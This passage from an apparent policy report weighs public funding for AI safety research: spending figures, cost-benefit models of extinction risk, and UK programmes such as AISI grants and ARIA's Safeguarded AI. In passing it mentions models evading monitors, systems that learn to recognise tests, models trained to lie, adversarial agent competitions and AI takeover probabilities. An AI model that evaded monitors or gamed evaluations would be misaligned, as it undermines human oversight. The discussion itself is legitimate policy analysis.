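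This suggests that public grants should normally require recipients to publish what they find. Otherwise the government may be paying for one company's private advantage. There have to be exceptions, since a paper on how a model evades its monitors could help people who want to build such a model. For sensitive results, Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only some of the details.

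Safety research also overlaps with research that makes AI more capable. Incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability work, but alignment and reliability research is harder to separate because it often makes a system more useful. That gives companies a reason to do this research without public money, but also to keep the results to themselves. Governments that see AI as a source of military or economic strength may be equally reluctant to share.

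Countries can also leave the work to one another. A government that funds safety research pays the full cost, while the whole world shares the benefit. It may also fear that a rival will spend the same money on weapons. The incentive to leave the work to others depends on the research. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified) needs to happen only once, and a country with a large AI industry might gain enough from it to pay alone, like the large developer to which the deception test was worth 12. Free-riding is therefore a more serious obstacle to funding in a small country than in the United States or China, where it is a poor excuse for not paying.

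In other cases, safety depends on the least careful developer. If that developer can cause a disaster, more research elsewhere won't help unless they use the results.

Blomquist and colleagues also see two risks in the label. If governments treat safety findings as common property, companies may invest less in producing them. And if safety is seen as everyone's responsibility, the few developers with the most power to improve it may escape some of the blame.

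### Can companies study their own products honestly?

Even a company that spends heavily on safety research has a conflict of interest, because it decides which risks its staff investigate and which results they publish. A researcher who finds a serious flaw two weeks before a launch has to report it to an employer that will lose money by delaying. Public funding would let people with no stake in the product choose what to study and publish the results.

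Outside researchers also have a conflict of interest if the industry funds them. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. According to Manifund, startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes some of Mercor's competitors. The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to become one of the largest donors, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

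Some philanthropies have rules to protect their independence. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, said in October that by default it would give away its shares in any AI company it invests in. Governments have their own interests too, including the success of their national AI companies.

The main objection to publicly funding independent research is that developers have the models, the expert staff and the computing power. A university researcher usually can't examine the weights of a leading commercial model, and a method that works on a smaller model may fail on the most advanced ones. Independent research could therefore be more trustworthy than developers' own work but answer less useful questions.

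This is a strong objection to funding outsiders to do interpretability research or large experiments on frontier models, but a weaker one to funding them to work on theory, design tests or check published results. Money can also reduce outsiders' disadvantage. Coefficient Giving is paying Redwood Research, an independent non-profit, more than $70 million over two years, and in October the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But even well-funded researchers can't study the internals of a closed model unless the company agrees or a law compels it to give them access.

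### What companies and philanthropies spend

Companies' spending on safety research is hard to establish, partly because they can decide what counts as safety, so researchers have mostly used proxies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, each costing $1 million to $3 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $300 million to $900 million a year. Nobody outside the companies knows which end is closer, but both are far below the estimated $5 billion or more that OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2024, according to Trout.

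Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of each company's published research that concerns safety, but acknowledges that the connection between this measure and real effort is dubious. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its other research secret will look more safety-minded on this measure than it is.

Philanthropic spending is easier to trace. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes courses, events and help for people changing careers, so the amount for research is smaller.

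Manifund's figures, last updated on November 1, cover 13 funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | For 2025, all published grants from two of its funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", including biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly other donors' money that it directs; 2026 is a target |
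| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | For 2026, an upper limit that includes animal welfare and other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety and governance work, mainly in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | All its grants, most of them for AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Research, career grants and new organisations |

The total is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but both numbers are probably too high. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and some goes to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used grantees' websites to estimate that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million went to AI. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is also $58 million higher than the funder's own, because the two define AI safety differently. Several of the 2026 figures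 are planned spending. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

Even after generous deductions, donors are spending far more than they were two years ago, so a government can no longer assume that a good project will go unfunded without its help. This spending doesn't refute the market-failure argument, which is about profit-seeking companies.

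Donors can change their minds, though. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The Navigation Fund once announced plans to give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have materialised and that the promise has disappeared from the foundation's website.

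## How much public spending can be justified?

The market-failure argument implies that governments should pay for some safety research, but it doesn't establish how much. One approach is to compare the cost with the value of the lives the spending might save. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) did this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He concluded that in most of the cases he considered, the country should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. That would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

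### The price of a small risk

American agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to decide whether a safety measure such as a stronger crash barrier is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

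On this measure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. A country facing a 1% risk of extinction should therefore be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove it. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the country can spread the cost over that time, at roughly 5–10% of income a year.

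Jones supports this with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least that high, so similar spending might be worthwhile. But the pandemic was fairly short, and Jones concedes that 4% was not clearly the right amount. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The comparison shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, but not that research is a good way to avoid them.

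### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After some years the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and if it doesn't, they enjoy the rest of their lives. They should keep spending on reducing the risk until another dollar spent that way is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

The chance of extinction after spending x is δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx). N is the population and α measures how well the spending works. Jones works out α from ξ and T in this table:

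| Symbol | Meaning | Main value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| V | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

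The 180 comes from dividing $10 million by average consumption of about $56,000 a year. Jones also assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that extra consumption becomes less valuable as they get richer. The main version places no value on future generations.

Jones approximates the best share of GDP to spend each year as the willingness to pay minus 1/(ξT), a deduction for how imperfectly the spending works. For example, a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years. Those 30 years are worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing them is worth 1.2 years of consumption, but only half the risk can be removed, so the willingness to pay is 0.6 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing, so this is 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting the deduction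 of 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%, leaves 40% of GDP.

As Jones points out, 40% is so large that the approximation no longer works. The exact answer is 15.8%. The approximation ignores diminishing returns, and accounting for these alone would lower the figure to about 21%. It also ignores that people who give up a large part of their income value the rest more highly. The approximation is more accurate for smaller sums. If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the willingness to pay halves to 30% and the approximation gives 10%, while the exact answer is 8.3%.

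The best share falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as today's population. As research becomes more effective, the best share rises and then falls. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, 15.8% if it would remove half, and 12.5% if it would remove 80%. The share falls at 80% because the country can get most of the benefit for less money.

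Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table, and then repeated the exercise with two changes:

| Version | Average best share of GDP | Runs where the best share is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
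| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In a third of the runs in the main version, the best budget is zero. Jones finds that this happens when ξ × T × willingness to pay is less than 1. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the money worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%, because the product would be 0.3.

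### A problem with the units

These percentages look much too high, because the model seems to contain a mix-up between one year's GDP and ten years' GDP. In the main case, people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

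A calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. In slides from August 2025, Jones states that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending would cost $85,000 per person. The first dollars spent would reduce risk by more than the average dollar, but each would still buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

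The mistake appears to be in how the model handles time. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years removes roughly ten times as much risk as spending it for one year, but also costs ten times as much. The model includes the extra benefit but not the extra cost. If it included both, T would drop out of the condition for spending nothing, which would become ξ × willingness to pay < 1. That product is 0.3 in the main case, so the best budget would be zero.

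When T is ten, correcting the problem changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would. So spending 15.8% of GDP is about right for a 10% risk of extinction, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. If the risk is below about 2.4% and the other main values are unchanged, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Most runs in the main simulation would give a spending level of zero.

Jones told Gilson that large actions are worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%". That could still be true, but only if the money reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumed. If the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, no spending is justified unless spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable half. The case for a very large budget is therefore much more sensitive to the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending than the published figures imply.

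### Opinions about the risk

Estimates of the risk are opinions and vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model would justify spending 8.3% of GDP. But the survey's questions also covered permanent human disempowerment, not just extinction, and weren't limited to the next ten years, so the figure doesn't fit the model well.

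*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates of existential risk from AI ranging from less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned on AI risk). "Superforecasters", people with good records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction from AI at about 3% by 2100. A good forecasting record is some evidence of judgement, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Metaculus users also have little reason to predict extinction, since the points the site awards would be worthless to them if they were right.

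Growiec and Prettner ask how much AI risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. They avoid choosing an estimate of "p(doom)", the slang term in their title for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it.

One model divides the risk from AI into four probabilities. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, the probability that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them is p₄. The total risk is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Setting all four probabilities at 0.5, as someone with no information might, gives a total risk of about 19%.

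The planner then compares two futures. If AI doesn't take over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If it does, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. The choice depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The results here assume that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year:

| θ | Largest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept |
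|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The text of the paper gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table and formulas give 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner favour values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave. At these values, consumption can raise a person's wellbeing only up to a limit. With θ at 1.5, their figures imply that people already have more than 99% of the maximum wellbeing, so growth can add very little and extinction would take away almost everything.

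This is why spending can be justified even when the estimated total risk is low. Growiec and Prettner illustrate a sceptical view in which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 1% chance of taking over. Its goals have a 1% chance of being wrong at the start and a 1% chance of going wrong later. The total risk is about 0.01%. But the extra growth comes only if AI takes over, and in that case the risk is about 2%, seven times what the planner would accept with θ at 1.5. They conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety research and that current efforts are insufficient.

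However, the 0.28% figure depends heavily on how far people now live above the minimum needed to survive. The calculations imply that they consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If they consumed 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 9%. A planner who would accept 9% would still prefer a smaller risk, so the higher figure weakens the case for refusing the technology more than the case for research. But a low tolerance for risk doesn't determine a research budget. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that if research can't reduce the danger enough, the planner might do better not to build the technology at all.

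### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess. Trying values from 0 to 0.99 is a sensible way to show the uncertainty, but those values are also guesses, so the average of 8.1% isn't evidence that the spending would reduce the risk. The evidence on what research grants have achieved doesn't provide a value for ξ either.

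More detailed models have the same difficulty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. These results depend on the values Gan chose for how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge and how much that knowledge lowers the danger. The model is useful for comparing where the computing power might come from, but it can't show what a research grant would achieve.

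An alternative is to ask experts. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, because it is uncertain how well measures against catastrophic harm work. The specialists' judgement may be the best available, although it is still opinion.

In Jones's formula, returns also diminish very slowly. In the main case, a dollar is still half as effective as the first after the country has spent a year's GDP, about $31 trillion. Returns to research usually diminish much faster. A company safety researcher might cost $1 million to $3 million a year in pay and computing, so $310 billion, or 1% of GDP, would support between 100,000 and 310,000 people for a year, compared with perhaps 300 at the leading companies now. No government could quickly find that many qualified researchers,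 and once it had funded the best projects, the rest of the money would go to much weaker ones. A small programme could therefore be very good value even if a huge one would be wasteful.

Jones doesn't suggest spending all the money on research. In his slides, he asks whether the best response might be to slow AI development, or to concentrate on AI for narrow purposes such as medical research. Slowing down would cost people some of the income that faster progress would have brought, much as most of the 4% in the Covid comparison was lost activity rather than spending on vaccines or laboratories. So even if $310 billion a year is the right total, the research budget might be a small part of it. The total also includes spending by companies and donors, so the government's share would be smaller still.

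Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, to pay for safety research. The tax might also slow development a little by making computing more expensive. In his slides, he calls a smaller sum, $100 billion or about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward" to justify. It is easier to justify than 8%, but under the main assumptions the unit problem applies to it too.

### A third of AI research budgets

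Many people prefer a simple rule to an uncertain model. The best-known rule comes from Bengio, Hinton and others, who in 2023 asked governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

For a government, the result depends heavily on what counts as its AI research budget. The US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A third of that is about $1.1 billion. In 2021 a national commission recommended raising this spending to $32 billion by fiscal 2026, a third of which would be almost $11 billion. Both amounts are far below Jones's $310 billion.

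A legislature can write the rule into a budget, and safety funding then rises automatically when the government spends more on making AI capable. The rule also doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of extinction. But no calculation shows that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. An agency could also meet the target by cutting its other AI research, or by relabelling ordinary reliability work as safety.

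A fixed share of public research is also only loosely connected to the danger, because private companies develop most frontier models. If those companies tripled their spending on more capable models, the public target wouldn't change. The rule would be more demanding if it applied to companies. A third of the $5 billion or more that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 is about $1.7 billion, more than a third of the federal non-defence budget for AI research.

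### How well would a programme have to work?

A government can use break-even analysis to calculate how effective a programme would need to be to cover its cost, without first choosing a value for its effectiveness.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion safety research programme has to prevent 1,000 expected deaths to break even. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about three in a million, for example from 1% to 0.9997%. Under Jones's main assumptions, $10 billion would achieve a little over a third of that, so the programme would have to be between two and three times as effective as Jones assumed. That seems quite plausible if the first research projects are much more effective than the average across $31 trillion worth of projects.

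However, nobody could tell whether the programme had succeeded, because no test can distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.9997% chance. Supporters of almost any project could claim an effect that small, even if the project did nothing or made AI more dangerous. The calculation shows that a $10 billion programme isn't absurdly expensive for what it might prevent, but a funder still needs some other reason to believe that the research it funds will help.

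At least one study has used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

Smaller disasters provide a firmer basis for this kind of calculation. RAND describes an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger as exploring what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), they used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to sketch plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short of a national catastrophe. A $10 billion programme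 would pay for itself by preventing ten incidents that cost $1 billion each, so people could support it without believing that AI might cause extinction. But companies already have commercial reasons to prevent many ordinary failures, so some of the research might happen without public funding.

Better estimates of these losses are possible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would probably improve estimates of a disaster's cost more than estimates of its probability, since insurers have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

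Breaking even is also a low standard. The value of a statistical life is the most a safety measure should cost per death prevented, and many measures cost far less. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones working in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. American agencies don't usually compare domestic safety rules with foreign aid, but they must choose among domestic programmes. A safety research grant that prevents deaths at $9 million each meets the standard, but the same money might save more people if the government spent it on preparing for pandemics.

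Most real requests are much smaller than the sums in the economic models. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed spending $1.5 billion over five years on AI that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, for safety-critical uses. That is $300 million a year, about a thousandth of Jones's minimum, and it would break even if it prevented 150 expected deaths over the five years. The federal testing centre's appropriation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 would break even if it prevented one expected death.

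## How do governments pay for safety research now?

Existing programmes are tiny compared with the sums in the economic models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-funded government body of its kind, with a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) for the 2025/26 financial year. The American testing centre gets about an eighth as much.

Governments fund safety research in five main ways. They run their own institutes, give grants to outside researchers, set up agencies to pursue ambitious technical goals, offer prizes, and provide free computing power. The method affects who chooses the research and who owns the results. A method that works well for testing an unreleased model may be a poor way to develop a new theory.

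### Institutes inside government

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to AISI, its staff test leading models before release, research ways to reduce the risks, and tell British and allied policymakers what they find.

The institute's managers choose its projects, within priorities that ministers set. The government owns the results, since the Crown holds the copyright in civil servants' work. (In the United States, work by federal employees has no copyright, so anyone there can reuse it.) The institute may not publish all of its results, since a company is more willing to share an unreleased model if the testers keep some findings private.

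An in-house institute suits work that needs classified information or early access to models, and it can give a minister an answer within a week. It is less suited to ideas that might take ten years to produce results, because the next minister can tell the staff to drop them.

In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last year than in the first. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan, so AISI got 12% of the settlement.

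In October 2026 the UK government added £120 million to AISI's funding, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The money is for testing models and developing technical standards as well as research.

Britain also has a Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started in November 2024 with about £8 million and focuses on national security. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists the intelligence agency GCHQ, AISI and the University of Oxford among the laboratory's partners. Such a partnership lets academics work with people who know about real attacks, though the academics presumably can't publish everything.

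### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds researchers outside government. Its first grant scheme, in 2024, offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from the effects of frontier models, for example in health, education and the media. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), outside reviewers assessed the applications, a panel of experts reviewed a shortlist, and AISI made the final choice.

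The organisers also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lottery. Reviewers can usually spot the best and worst applications but often disagree about those in between, so a lottery saves them time and gives unfashionable ideas a chance.

Recipients own what they produce. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The spillover argument for public funding depends on rival developers being able to use the results, and these terms allow that without the government having to own them.

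AISI selected 20 projects, then opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 for universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000. AISI's *Grants* requires applicants to propose research that would not happen without public money, a condition known as additionality. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what an applicant would have done without the grant, and every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on it.

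The Challenge Fund is fairly quick, with a decision due within about ten weeks of the first application. But AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones. A university can wait for the money, but a three-person non-profit may have to borrow to pay its first salaries. AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

AISI's best-known grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that don't attempt them. It began in July 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 per project, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

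Only part of the £27 million is public money. The funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies that sell AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

AISI oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said its contribution won't influence which projects win, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, but also a scientist from Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Finding enough experts with no ties to the industry would be difficult, but outsiders still have to take it partly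 on trust that donors don't influence the decisions.

When the government announced the first awards in February, it said a second round would open in the summer. The programme is now closed to applicants and is unlikely to run again in a similar form in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student needs three or four years of support, so professors who can't count on another grant may not take on new students.

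Grants suit problems where many different ideas are worth trying. They are also a good way to bring in newcomers. The Alignment Project, for example, invited researchers from fields outside computing, such as cognitive science. But £450,000 pays for only limited experiments on large models, so recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff.

### Agencies with a technical mission

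The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. Both agencies give an expert, called a programme director at ARIA, a large budget and a technical goal. Reviewers comment on each proposal, but the director decides which projects to recommend and how they fit together, and has to justify the choices internally.

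ARIA's budget is £220 million in 2026/27 and should reach £400 million by 2029/30, according to DSIT. Its main safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million, about the same as AISI's planned annual budget.

The original aim was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. If an AI system proposed rerouting power across an electricity grid, for example, a "gatekeeper" would check the proposal against a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safety. It would let the proposal through only with a proof that the risk was low enough. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning this required.

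ARIA cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025. David Dalrymple, the programme director, had told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, because commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls the chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. The application deadline was close, and ARIA had already paid for teams to spend three and a half months preparing their applications.

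The rest of the programme now focuses on tools for proving that software is secure. It also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Teams can apply at any time, and funded teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build.

A conventional research council would have struggled to change course this quickly. Speed is valuable when the models change every few months, but sudden changes are hard on researchers who planned their work around the original goal. An agency of this kind suits an ambitious project that one well-informed person believes in and most reviewers would turn down, though its success depends heavily on that person being right.

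ARIA pays all of a project's costs, whereas British research councils generally pay universities 80%. It also doesn't own the results of the research it funds. Antonia Jenkinson, its chief financial and operations officer, explains in *Our approach to funding* (2024) that arguments over ownership can delay contracts for years or prevent them altogether. But an overseas company that later makes money from the results owes Britain a fee.

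These terms are designed to encourage start-ups and wouldn't on their own ensure that rival developers could use a safety finding, so some programmes add stricter ones. Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme on how AI agents can deal with each other securely, requires researchers to release their software under open-source licences. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) argues that nobody will adopt the tools if they are proprietary.

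### Prizes

Scaling Trust will also offer prizes from an initial pool of £8 million. Competitors will enter AI agents in an "Arena", where the agents must complete tasks with other agents without leaking data or otherwise breaking their owners' security rules. Judges will score the agents on both usefulness and security. Some teams will enter only to try to make other teams' agents break the rules.

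ARIA plans to share £250,000 among the challenges each quarter and award a £1 million grand prize each season. If a season also lasts a quarter, as the roadmap suggests, £8 million would pay for six seasons. ARIA expected the Arena to be running by the last quarter of 2026, but it is now due to open in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The Arena will be a physical site in Britain where agents run small businesses that trade with each other and sell real products.

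With a prize, the sponsor chooses the problem and the scoring rule but doesn't have to guess which team will do best. Competitors in the Arena keep their agents secret during the season, but winners must make them open-source to collect the money. A team with a valuable agent can keep it private by giving up the prize.

Prizes don't help people who can't afford to start. A team with a one in ten chance of winning £1 million can expect £100,000 on average, so entering makes no financial sense if its agent would cost £300,000 to build. ARIA therefore also offers grants of £200,000 to £2 million, some for basic agents that any competitor can copy and improve.

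DARPA has used prizes on a larger scale. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in software. The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The organisers could plant flaws in the software and count how many each system found.

Alignment is harder to judge, because no test can establish that a very capable system will remain safe in situations its makers haven't thought of. A prize for the system that behaves best in a test might go to one that has learned to recognise the test. Prizes could still work for narrower problems, such as building a lie detector for models that the organisers have made to lie, because the organisers would know the right answers.

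### Free computing power

Governments can also give researchers time on publicly funded computers. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and the government plans to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold. Researchers apply by describing their project, and those who win an allocation generally keep ownership of their results. The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, described earlier. One federal spending bill gave it $30 million in new money, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

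Computing power suits researchers who have a team and an idea but can't afford to run the experiments. They can't use it to pay salaries, and a supercomputer is of limited use for studying the internals of a commercial model if the owner won't share its weights. The resources also support AI research of every kind, so only some of the spending can count as safety funding.

Companies offer computing too. Nvidia has pledged British researchers $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million (about £37 million) a year, in computing capacity rather than grant money. British cloud companies are supposed to provide the capacity, but in mid-October neither their names nor the terms were settled, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Researchers from Imperial College and from groups led by Oxford and University College London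 will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats.

### What Britain's October package buys

The extra money for AISI was part of a package worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Much of the package has little to do with safety research, including £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, £18 million for a chip design academy, £30 million for regional mayors, and £15 million for a prize for using AI to solve public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

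Of the large items, AISI's £120 million, about a fifth of the total, fits the definition of safety research most clearly. Another £130 million is for cyber defence. This should limit the damage if someone misuses AI, but most of it will pay for defending computer systems and finding their weaknesses, not for research on making AI models safe.

The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to classify. It will use AI to detect dangerous diseases earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. That would help in a natural epidemic or if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but it wouldn't make a model less likely to help the attacker. Legislators who want safer models and those who want better protection against outbreaks could both support the lab, though for different purposes.

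The AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in backing, but only £100 million is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. HM Treasury lists the public and company contributions separately.

A credit is a right to use a company's product up to a certain value. The company sets the price, so £100 million of credits may cost it much less to provide. If half the price is profit, they cost it £50 million. The lab also can't use credits to hire a biologist or buy a freezer, so the £300 million figure overstates what it can spend. The credits are still worth having, especially if they come with access to models that most customers can't use.

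The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. The lab may find it awkward to criticise the safeguards of the companies that supply its models, though this would matter more if it evaluated the models instead of developing vaccines.

Even the larger AISI budget is small compared with what AI companies spend. Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. The extra £120 million is about $160 million, or 1.3% of that.

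### The United States

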